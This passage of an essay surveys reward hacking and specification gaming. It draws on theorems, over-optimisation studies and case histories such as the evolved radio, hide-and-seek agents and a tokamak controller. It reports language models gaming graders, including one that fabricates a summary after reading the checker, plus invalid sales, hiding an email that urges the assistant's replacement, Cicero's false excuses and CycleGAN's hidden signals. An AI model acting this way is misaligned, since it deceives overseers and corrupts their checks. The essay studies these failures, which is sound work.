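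Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it and the true reward rank all policies identically, or if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value. The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Random choice allows small adjustments to these frequencies in every direction, so unless one of those two conditions holds, some adjustment raises one reward and lowers the other. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't help, because small adjustments are still possible among them. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

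The theorem shows that exploits exist, not that a search will find them. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts a dishwashing reward as hackable if some policy would leave the dishes dirty and solve climate change, although no robot is likely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a better definition would count a result as reward hacking only if the true reward falls below a set threshold, and would exclude scores that were never reasonable proxies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the strict definition but applies it to only two policies, the best one under a repaired reward and a reference policy, so a proxy can realistically count as unhackable.

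Skalse and colleagues also concluded that if the true reward covers everything people value, a reward for one narrow task is only a proxy for it and so will be hackable. This matters for a household robot, which can break things while it cleans, but much less for the circle-packing search, which returns only a list of centres and whose score puts packings in the same order a mathematician would.

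### How much an omission can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out how bad the result can get when a proxy omits some of what people want. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- A person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so reducing one makes room for more of another.
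- The proxy rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
- The system keeps optimising until the proxy can go no higher.

If the system settles on a final state under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, lowering an omitted attribute would free resources for one that the proxy includes, so the proxy could still rise.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy it optimises is the sum of revenue and engagement only. Utility is the sum of all four attributes, and the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 5, so that utility is 20 and the proxy is 10. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are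 zero. At that point the proxy has risen from 10 to about 14.1, while utility has fallen from 20 to about 14.1.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. The main condition is that no attribute can grow or shrink forever while total utility stays above a fixed level. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, full optimisation will push utility below any given level.

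Many narrow tasks don't meet these assumptions. The worst the boat could do was never finish, so the possible loss was small. Some omitted features don't compete with the score. For example, a Go program can win with moves people find ugly without giving up anything its designers wanted. The assumption of complete optimisation matters too. In the recommendation example, utility rises at first and falls only later, so a designer who stopped early enough would end with more utility than at the start.

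### Capability thresholds and over-optimisation

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) measured how true reward changes as optimisation gets stronger. The researchers built nine flawed proxies for the true reward across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, then checked the true reward. As the networks got larger, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size, which the researchers called a phase transition.

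In one traffic task, the intention was to keep commutes short, but the written objective was to maximise the average speed of all the cars. A neural network controlled cars that were trying to join a highway. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the average speed higher but meant that the people in those cars never got to work. For example, if there are 20 cars and a merge slows them all to 27 metres per second, the average is lower than if one car stops and the other 19 continue at 30, which gives an average of 28.5.

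The type of error in the proxy seems to have mattered. Four proxies gave the right features the wrong weights, and only one of these led to a fall in true reward. Four others replaced or dropped a feature, and three of these led to a fall, as did the ninth, which measured speed only near the merge. Nine proxies are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that leaving a feature out is worse than misjudging its importance. The results also show that tests on a weak system can be misleading. Someone who had tested only the smaller traffic networks would have concluded that average speed was a good proxy.

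Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use them as a stand-in for human judgement. Collecting enough human judgements to measure over-optimisation would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

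The simpler of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured the strength of optimisation by a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − bd),

where a and b depend on the proxy. The first term is the benefit of choosing better answers. The second grows with the square of d, so it eventually takes over.

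With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gold score is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. By d = 8 it is back to 1.6, and at d = 10 it is zero, no better than an answer picked at random. Beyond that, optimisation makes the answers worse than they were at the start. In general, the peak is at a/2b and the return to zero is at a/b. (These values of a and b are only for illustration. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers.)

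The researchers chose the curve's form using data for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 (a d of about 3.2). Larger reward models and more training data both reduced over-optimisation. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a slightly different curve, which also rose and then fell.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether larger models exploit flawed proxies more. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks did, while Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model over-optimised about as much as a smaller one. But Gao's team compared only two sizes, and both models could write reasonable answers from the start, whereas in Pan's traffic task only the larger networks found the exploit.

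The curve is hard to use in practice because finding the peak requires the gold score, and a developer who has only the proxy sees a score that keeps rising. The gold model was also only an imitation of human judgement, so the experiment could not measure the gap between what people choose and what they want.

### Training against an exact standard

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that avoids a learned gold standard. It used policies that allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. A language model had to explain each decision by naming the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features are enough to settle each decision. The true reward is high for an explanation that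 names the relevant features and no others.

The researchers trained a small, four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on either the exact reward or one of several flawed versions. Before training, its true reward was 0.731. The table shows its true reward after training, with two numbers where they did two runs.

| Score used in training | True reward at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
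| Exact reward | 0.838, 0.905 | Explanations improved |
| Are the named features enough to settle the decision? | 0.667, 0.639 | The model named too many features |
| Is the decision itself right? | 0.714 | The score hit its maximum and learning mostly stopped |
| Exact reward, with a 15% chance of misreading each feature | 0.678, 0.648 | Errors drowned out much of the signal |
| Exact reward for an outdated policy | 0.875, 0.840 | No harm |

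The model exploited the check for sufficient features by padding its answers, since naming an extra feature can never make an explanation fail this check. In one late example, it named eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. By the end of the first run, the proxy score was 0.940. Without the exact reward, the run would have looked like a great success, although the explanations had become worse than before training.

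By the end of training, the outdated policy's scores were too low by more than 0.3 on average, but they still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and the model learned about as well from them as from the exact reward. This agrees with Skalse and colleagues' definition, which depends only on how the two rewards rank policies. Arunkumar and colleagues could often predict which flawed scores would do harm by checking beforehand how often each one ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The check that led to padding did so about 21% of the time.

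The size of the harm is less certain. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the same check always reduced the true reward compared with exact training, and in seven the loss was more than two standard errors. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also found weak evidence that the harm appears only above a certain level of capability. One model lost almost nothing when it started at 0.672, but lost 0.087 when extra preparation raised its starting point to 0.764. All the training used small models and one type of task, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere.

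### Models that understand the intention

One objection is that most of these systems had no information about the intention except the score. The boat-racing agent had no way to learn what a race is for. A large language model is trained on a lot of text about races, exams and sales targets, so perhaps it will infer what people want and do that instead of maximising the score.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings where an unintended action scores well. In one, a model acting as a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing the assistant. In two others, a programming problem includes one test that expects a wrong answer. Every leading model tested exploited the score at least some of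 the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Newer models have replaced these, so the paper's exact rates are probably out of date.

A data-entry task shows most clearly that ignorance isn't the whole explanation. The model had to complete several short tasks and save the answers, but the file that should have contained an article to summarise was empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the article was missing and read the program that would check its work. The program checked only the format of the answers, so the model made up a summary in the right format, even though it had enough information to know that the summary was worthless.

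Training seems to make this behaviour more common. The researchers compared four pairs of models, before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. The later model exploited the score more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming and data-entry settings and 43% in the others, which may reflect how much of the training involved code. Part of the increase comes from greater ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit anything. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort exploited the score more often at high effort, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

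Those who raise the objection can reply that the models misunderstood the task. The data-entry instructions said that a program would check for an answer to every problem, so a model might reasonably conclude that the user wanted every slot filled. The researchers accept that some settings may be ambiguous, but most had at least one model that rarely exploited them.

They also told the models not to use the exploit. This reduced exploits in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Invalid sales almost disappeared, but the programming exploits fell much less. The objection is partly right, since models that can understand an intention often follow it when someone states it clearly. But if misunderstanding were the only cause, a direct instruction should have stopped the exploits altogether.

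Understanding the user's intention also gives less protection when a model is only one part of a search. In a system like AlphaEvolve, a language model may write every candidate to serve that intention, but another program selects which candidates to keep using only their scores, so an accidental exploit can still spread.

Direct instructions have a further weakness, which Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge. They could write precise instructions because they had designed the settings and knew the exploits. Someone using a model for real work would not know every possible exploit in advance, so their instructions would have to be more general and would probably work less well.

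## Whether a narrow task confines the search

Designers who can't list every exploit may not be able to avoid them by keeping the task small, because a score usually depends on more than the task's description suggests. Even the score for playing one game or designing one circuit may depend on a simulator, a circuit board or another program, and a candidate that affects any of these may score well without doing the task.

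### Chess on paper and chess in a room

In *Rich domain*, Yudkowsky calls a domain "rich" if it meets two conditions. The first is that its search space is too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies. The second is that what people know about how the domain works doesn't let them easily rule out particular events or show that a particular goal can't be achieved. Richness comes in degrees and is relative to the intelligence of the people judging the domain.

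As a formal game, chess meets only the first condition. Nobody can examine every good way of playing, but the rules set absolute limits. A player can never move twice in a row, and a bishop that starts on a light square can never reach a dark one. Yudkowsky's *Logical game* calls this version "logical chess", in which the board and the two players are the whole universe and the rules of chess are its laws of physics.

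A chess game played in a room can be won by means other than good moves. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* gives examples such as annoying the opponent, bribing or drugging them, switching pieces while they look away, or sabotaging the cameras so that they appear to have cheated. The entry argues that nearly all real problems are like this, because most things in the world affect many others. Yudkowsky falls back on logical tic-tac-toe as an example of a domain that is certainly narrow. *Rich domain* ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than logical Go.

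In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's AI class at the University of Texas at Austin held a contest in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Lehman and colleagues recount that one entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The move was legal but useless in the game itself, and it won because the opponents were programs running on computers with limited memory.

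Still, a system can't always use a physical connection. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but according to Arbital this probably gives no one any control over the Moon. A trial-and-error search also needs the connection to change its scores. AlphaGo Zero trained on computers in real rooms, but its score came from the rules of Go, so bribing a referee could never have raised it. A language model has less need to find such a route by chance, since it may have read about bribery. For a narrow task, then, the important questions are which parts of the surroundings affect the score and whether candidates can affect those parts.

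### A circuit that picked up radio waves

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor, but Paul Layzell left capacitors out to see whether an oscillator could evolve without them. Each candidate was a pattern of switch settings on a board that connected ten transistors. A computer set the switches, waited five milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle, and sampled the physical circuit's output 20 times over the next two milliseconds.

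The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second. A candidate's score was the strength of its output plus a term that grew as the frequency got steadier and closer to the target. Strength counted even if the output was only noise. In preliminary trials, Layzell had rewarded only oscillation, but the circuits almost never oscillated by chance, so the search had nothing to improve.

Ten of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their signals were weak and their frequency was unstable. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The metal tracks of the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high electrical resistance needed to pick up the faint signals. Each measurement lasted only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, so a radio signal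 that held steady for that long could be mistaken for an oscillation.

The scoring treated any signal coming out of a circuit as if it had started there. Layzell had anticipated interference from British mains electricity, which hums at 50 cycles per second, so the score gave no credit for frequencies of 60 or below. Other influences from the room still affected the circuits. Some of the genuine oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope, because current had been flowing through it. Replacing the transistors in one typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%.

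Bird and Layzell conclude that a search on real hardware can exploit any physical property that influences the circuit. They could have constrained the search to get circuits that were easier to understand, but they would have given up the unconventional designs they were looking for.

### Mistakes in simulated physics

A simulator excludes soldering irons and stray radio waves, but it introduces programming mistakes. In Robert Feldt's aircraft-braking simulation, an overflow made the program count enormous forces as zero. Feldt suspected the simulator only after finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm. The design assumed that the force calculation would be correct for any controls the search produced, but it was correct only for forces small enough for the computer to store. Feldt later proposed a use for this kind of result in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software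 Development Phases* (1999), which suggests evolving programs at the start of a project to find out which inputs are difficult and what effect each requirement has.

Agents trained to play hide-and-seek produced a longer series of surprises. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored 1 when no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. An early version of the arena had no edges. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the arena and set a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside it.

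The hiders then learned to build forts from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. The hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the arena before the seekers could move. The researchers thought this would be the last stage, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But after 380 million games, seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then riding the box to the fort. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, so an agent standing on a box could hold it and move both. The researchers had, in effect, assumed that agents needed a floor to push against. The hiders also learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that forced them through the wall.

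OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* reports that the team didn't know its environment supported some of these strategies. The score rewarded staying out of sight, which is the aim of hide-and-seek, so a faulty score doesn't explain them.

### A controller trained inside a model of Doom

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber replaced the simulator with a neural network. The network learned from 10,000 sessions of the video game Doom, in which a player moved at random while monsters threw fireballs at it. It learned to predict the next frame and whether the player would die. The researchers then trained a small controller using only these predictions. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

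In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters in the learned model from firing at all. If a fireball started to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in certain ways. Neither method works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber had reasoned that a learned model could replace the game if it was accurate enough. But this model was trained only on random play, and its predictions could go badly wrong in situations that random play rarely reached. The controller could also read the model's internal state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

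The researchers made the model's predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature, instead of blocking each trick individually. A trick that relies on one exact prediction then often fails. The table shows average survival times.

| Temperature | In the learned model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
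| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player who moves at random survives for 210 steps in the real game, and the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures did worse than that. At 0.10, the controller's behaviour had little to do with this, because the model's monsters never fired whatever it did. Raising the temperature to 1.15 made the controller much better at the real game, but raising it further made the model too hard to learn from. Scores inside the model only fell as the temperature rose, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to test controllers in the real game to find the best setting.

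### StarCraft units that left the area

The battles in the StarCraft benchmark described earlier also depended on a second program. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), the goal is to win as many battles as possible against an army that the game's built-in AI commands using hand-written rules. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without shaping rewards, scores rose and the team thought training was going well. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the units had left the "field of control", the area in which the agents commanded them. Outside it, the built-in AI took over the units and fought quite competently.

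The designers had assumed that the agents would give the orders until the battle ended. They fixed the problem by changing how the boundary worked, so that the built-in AI could no longer step in.

### The hallucinated Oracle

Some exploits stay hidden until a better search method comes along. NetHack, a game from 1987, sends the player down through a dungeon full of monsters. In one standard task, an agent earns 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. No method had made meaningful progress on this task without using human demonstrations. In *Motif* (2023), Martin Klissarov and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of on-screen messages and say which suggested better play. They trained a second reward on these judgements and added it to the 50 points. Their agent succeeded about 30% of the time. (Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40%.)

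The researchers found that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. This made it hallucinate, so monsters looked like other characters. It then stayed near a monster without attacking, even if the monster attacked it, until the monster looked like the Oracle. The code that awarded the points checked only whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle, on the assumption that nothing else would.

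An agent trained only on the task's own reward did not find this exploit. The agent that found it had learned to survive and fight from the added reward, and it needed both skills to reach and eat the mold. As with the average-speed proxy in the traffic simulation, tests with weaker systems had not revealed the problem. Dharna and colleagues conclude that people should never assume an environment is free of exploits.

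But the stronger search could also find the intended solution. When the researchers changed the task so that success didn't count during a hallucination, the agent still did well, though it succeeded less often. When they instead kept the original scoring and reworded the language model's instructions, with nearly the same meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle rather than use the exploit.

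### Why the next exploit may be close by

Most of these loopholes had a fix, so designers might expect to reach a point where none remain. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, another of Yudkowsky's entries, argues that in a rich domain they often won't:

1. A search returns X, the highest-scoring solution it can find, and the designers don't want it.
2. They add a penalty that covers X.
3. The penalty leaves in place whatever made X score well, and solutions similar to X often share it.
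4. The search now returns X′, the best solution that the penalty doesn't cover, which may be only slightly different from X.
5. The designers penalise X′, and so on. Even if the search eventually returns something acceptable, a more capable system will consider more solutions, and one of those may be a new exploit.

In Yudkowsky's example, a hypothetical AI whose objective is human happiness starts by telling jokes and taking out people's rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it switches to cocaine. They ban every listed drug, and it plans research into an unlisted one. They ban it from giving people any drugs, and it pays others to do it. After several more patches, it goes back to taking out the rubbish and all seems well, until it works out how to alter people's brains directly.

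The replacement is likely to be as bad as the original because, as *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, the unwanted behaviour probably scored highly. A solution that closely resembles it will often score nearly as well, for the same bad reason.

The argument holds only if the domain is rich and the designers lack an exact definition of success. Tic-tac-toe is too simple. If designers forbid a logical player to use the centre square, they can check that none of the other eight is a near-copy of it. In chess, people can't list all the winning moves, but they can define checkmate exactly, so a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches to specify which positions count as wins.

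One reader commented that the argument is right but limited in scope. Nobody sensible would try to build an advanced AI by maximising something and ruling out the bad ways of doing it, the reader said, because that approach looks doomed. In narrow domains, however, people build systems in roughly this way all the time, adding penalties and conditions to a score as problems appear.

A better reply for narrow domains is that the next exploit may not matter. A search that keeps its highest-scoring result will return an exploit only if the exploit scores higher than the best intended solution the search can find. Suppose the best intended solution scores 80, and the exploits score 100, 95, 90 and 70. Once the designers patch the first three exploits, the search returns the intended solution, even if they don't know about the fourth.

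OpenAI's Minecraft agents may be a real example. They earned rewards for obtaining items, and they could make an item appear without crafting it by closing a menu at the right moment. An agent was rewarded for this phantom item but couldn't use it. Agents trained from a general model got stuck collecting these items and didn't even learn what they needed to make a pickaxe. Agents that started from a model of the first few minutes of human play learned to craft real tools. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent can use real tools to earn larger rewards later, the phantom items are no longer worth collecting, although the loophole is still there.

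### Patches that failed and patches that held

Charles Ofria's digital organisms fit Yudkowsky's argument well. They were small programs that copied themselves, and performing certain tasks let them copy faster. Ofria wanted to study how they coped with high mutation rates, so he tried to stop their copying speed from improving. After each mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant in a test environment, and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying when they appeared.

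Ofria gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying speeds kept rising because the organisms now performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and if it got through, it could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria then fixed the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. The earlier versions had let organisms behave differently in the test than they did afterwards, and organisms could evolve more than one way to exploit that difference.

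William Punch worked with a group of physicists to search for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms to score each arrangement. The search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to prevent this, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. They seem to have assumed that a model that worked for realistic arrangements would work for any arrangement. But two rounds are too few to show that the patching would never have ended, since Ofria also needed more than one attempt.

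In many other cases patching worked. Karl Sims's simulated swimmers twitched small body parts very fast, because the simulator's simple way of calculating motion built up errors at high speed that pushed them through the water. His jumping creatures knocked two of their own corners together, triggering a bug that threw them into the air. After Sims fixed both problems, the creatures evolved many realistic ways of moving. Nick Cheney's soft robots shrank to a few cells, because the simulator used coarser time steps for smaller bodies. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the upward force that corrected this let them vibrate across the floor. Cheney's team raised the minimum size, adjusted the time steps and added damping. In the video game NERO, robots wiggled up and over walls until the developers fixed a bug in the game engine, after which the robots walked round them.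 Lehman and colleagues report that changing GenProg's tests or banning certain behaviour eventually stopped its exploits too.

These successes are good evidence that patching is often practical. But when researchers say that a patch worked, they usually mean that the next results looked right, so they could have missed an exploit that looked like a normal solution. They also mostly tested their patches against much the same search as before, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about what happens as a system becomes more capable. The NetHack case supports that part of his argument, because a stronger search found an exploit that had been there all along.

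### When patching can finish

Designers can be most confident of patching every loophole when they can define success exactly and the score depends only on the candidate itself. The circle-packing puzzle meets both conditions. As long as candidates can't tamper with the evaluator, the only loopholes are mistakes in its code, such as rounding errors. People can find and correct these, and once the code is right, even a much stronger search would find nothing to exploit. The same is true of chess and Go as abstract games, although nobody can search them completely.

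Unintended solutions are harder to rule out in a simulator, because its designers have to correctly model every situation the search can reach, including ones they never meant to simulate. Fixes seem to last longer when they remove the cause of the false score. For example, calculating motion more accurately stops simulated creatures from gaining speed by twitching any part of their bodies. A rule against putting atoms in the same place blocks one false result but leaves the rest of a faulty energy model unchanged. Even if one search can't exploit a simulator, a stronger one might, so designers have to check again when they switch.

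A search is even harder to confine when it uses real hardware. Layzell could have shielded the circuits from radio waves, but no one could have listed everything else in the laboratory that might affect them. Testing a finished circuit in another room, with different transistors, would expose many of these dependencies without anyone having to identify them first.

People also find it hard to judge whether a search has finished. Baker and colleagues expected the fourth stage of strategies in their hide-and-seek arena to be the last, but two more followed. They wrote that the arena has a bounded set of strategies and will probably not produce a seventh stage, and they may well be right.

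## Telling a discovery from an exploit

Before designers can patch loopholes, they have to decide which surprising solutions are loopholes. Krakovna and colleagues doubted that anyone could do this impartially. They placed unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with AlphaGo's Move 37 at the desirable end and the robot arm that flipped its Lego block at the undesirable end, and wrote that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". In their view, whether a surprise is welcome depends on whether the task specification was correct.

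This is true but hard to use, because designers often learn that a specification was wrong only when they see a solution they dislike. It also makes the difference between a discovery and an exploit depend on what people want. Researchers who use a video game to test a learning algorithm may only want to know whether it can raise a given score, and finding a loophole shows that it can, but someone who wants a stack of blocks will consider a loophole a failure.

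One result from a robot arm experiment could count as either a discovery or an exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe a team that disabled the arm's gripper, expecting that the arm could then only push a small box around a table. The search found a way for the arm to hit the box so that the box forced the gripper's fingers open and lodged between them. This defeated the purpose of the experiment, but it would have been useful to an engineer whose robot had a jammed gripper.

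Many cases are easy to judge once the purpose is fixed. For example, GenProg's empty list was a failure for anyone who wanted sorted numbers. The spectrum claim is most convincing when the purpose includes things nobody has written down.

### Four tests

Four tests can help with these harder cases:

- **Endorsement:** Do the designers approve of the solution once they understand how it works?
- **Independent measure:** Does it also score well on a measure that the search did not use?
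- **Transfer:** Does it work outside the evaluator, for example on a real machine instead of in a simulator?
- **Constraints and interests:** Does it respect limits that experts take for granted, and the interests of other people?

Each of the four tests has a weakness. A system can influence the people whose endorsement it needs. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a navigation system that keeps drivers satisfied with its directions by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. A second measure can omit the same thing as the first. A solution can work perfectly in the real world and still do harm. The fourth test relies on someone noticing the unstated constraint that matters, because nobody can list them all.

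### A plasma held by the wrong coils

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to keep very hot plasma away from its walls. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network to run all 19 control coils of a research tokamak in Switzerland, adjusting their voltages 10,000 times a second. The network learned in a simulation of the plasma and electric currents, then ran on the real machine without further training. The researchers rewarded it for keeping the plasma close to a target position, shape and current, and penalised it heavily for breaking listed limits, such as the maximum current in a coil. They otherwise specified as little as possible, to give the algorithm room to find its own method. In one published test, the typical error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 cm, within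 their 2 cm target.

An early controller used this freedom to keep the plasma stable for two seconds with coils meant for a different purpose, Martin Riedmiller, one of the researchers, told the podcast TalkRL. Nobody had planned this, and the physicists who ran the tokamak had not thought it would work. They would never have used the coils that way, because it put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine, and they asked the team not to do it again in case something broke. Riedmiller's team had not known about the strain, so nothing in the task specification discouraged it. Once they added a rule against this use of the coils, training produced a different controller.

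The early controller did very well on two of the tests. It held a real plasma in a real machine, so its success was not a quirk of the simulator or the score. It failed the fourth test, because the physicists took it for granted that a controller should not damage the tokamak. Their endorsement was mixed, because they refused to use the controller again but, according to Riedmiller, gained a new physical insight from it. People can therefore learn from a solution they should not use. The case also shows that testing for transfer can be dangerous, since the machine was at risk only once the controller left the simulator.

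In a second result from the project, the goal covered only the plasma's position and current. The system made the plasma less elongated, which removed an instability that makes elongated plasmas hard to control. Degrave and colleagues list this among the interesting behaviours that hint at what learned controllers could do. But elongated plasmas hold their heat better, and in an experiment that needed one, the same behaviour would have avoided the hard part of the task.

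### Overbets and a 20-metre lens

Experts' first reactions are an unreliable guide to whether an unexpected strategy is sound. Libratus's huge poker bets, or overbets, looked like the mistakes of bad players, but the professionals who lost to it said afterwards that they would make more of them. In interview remarks that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Noam Brown said that overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games. The professionals had also received a log each evening of every hand Libratus had held that day. This was a great advantage, since poker players normally see perhaps a third of an opponent's hands, but they still lost.

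Another evolutionary search produced a lens design that looked just as absurd. Earlier researchers had used a different kind of optimisation to identify two families of designs as probably the best possible. As Lehman and colleagues recount, Christian Gagné's team evolved a design that was twice as good and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A second measure of optical quality would probably not have exposed the problem, which was the design's size.

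A discovery differs from an exploit in that experts stop objecting to it once it has been explained. Poker players stopped objecting to overbets once they saw when the bets worked, but understanding the optics does not weaken the objection to a 20-metre lens. Even so, no exact thickness separates a good design from a useless one. A lens too thick for a camera might suit a large telescope, so in this case discoveries and exploits do lie on a spectrum.

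Overbets also show how to apply the fourth test when a solution works by making things hard for someone else. Brown recalls professionals with the second-best possible hand spending five minutes deciding whether Libratus had the best hand or was bluffing. This was bad for them, but they had agreed to play a game in which each side tries to put the other in that position.

Cicero, Meta's program for the version of Diplomacy in which players negotiate, is a less clear case. Its designers made its messages match its plans so that it would generally not lie about what it was going to do. Markus Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that when Cicero planned to turn on an ally, it stopped replying, and that it often opened the next round of talks by saying it had missed the ally's message. Players frequently forgave it. Diplomacy allows lying, so Cicero's opponents had no more reason to complain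 than the poker players did. But the designers' rule covered only what Cicero said about its plans, so it didn't prevent false excuses about the past.

### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN is a method for turning one kind of image into another, such as an aerial photograph into a map. It trains two networks together, one to turn photographs into maps and one to turn maps back into photographs. The results must look like real maps and real photographs, and a photograph that goes through both networks must come back almost unchanged. The second requirement is meant to make each map represent what its photograph shows.

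In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and a second turned those maps back into photographs. One photograph showed a white roof with black dots. The map showed only solid grey in that area, yet the reconstructed photograph had the dots in the right places. The first network had encoded the dots in the map as colour variations too faint to see, and the second had learned to decode them.

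The researchers tested this by adding random noise to the maps. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, invisible to the eye, damaged the reconstruction nearly as badly as far stronger noise. Saving a map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. They could also add a faint signal to almost any map and make the second network produce a photograph of their choice.

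Chu and colleagues use the word "cheat" for what the model does, but don't find it very surprising. A map leaves out details like the colour of a roof, so many different photographs correspond to the same map, and an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to rebuild its photograph exactly. The networks could therefore achieve the perfect reconstruction that the objective rewarded only by hiding the missing details in the map.

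The maps would look right to anyone judging them by eye, but the method would fail if someone saved a map as a JPEG and tried to reverse it. That may matter little to a person who only needs something that looks like a map, but anyone who takes a good reconstruction as proof that the map is faithful will be misled.

The table sets out how the four main cases do on each test.

| Solution | Endorsement | Independent measure | Transfer | Constraints and interests |
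|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak coils | As physics, but not for use | Good | Worked on the real machine | Strained the machine |
| Overbets | Yes, after the match | Beat professionals | Professionals adopted them | Within the rules of poker |
| Hidden photographs | No | Maps look right | Failed after JPEG compression | Depends on the use |
| 20-metre lens | No | Probably good | Impractical to build | Far too thick |

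Counting the tests a solution passes is not enough to judge it. The tokamak controller did well on two tests and partly satisfied another, but a single failure ruled it out.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

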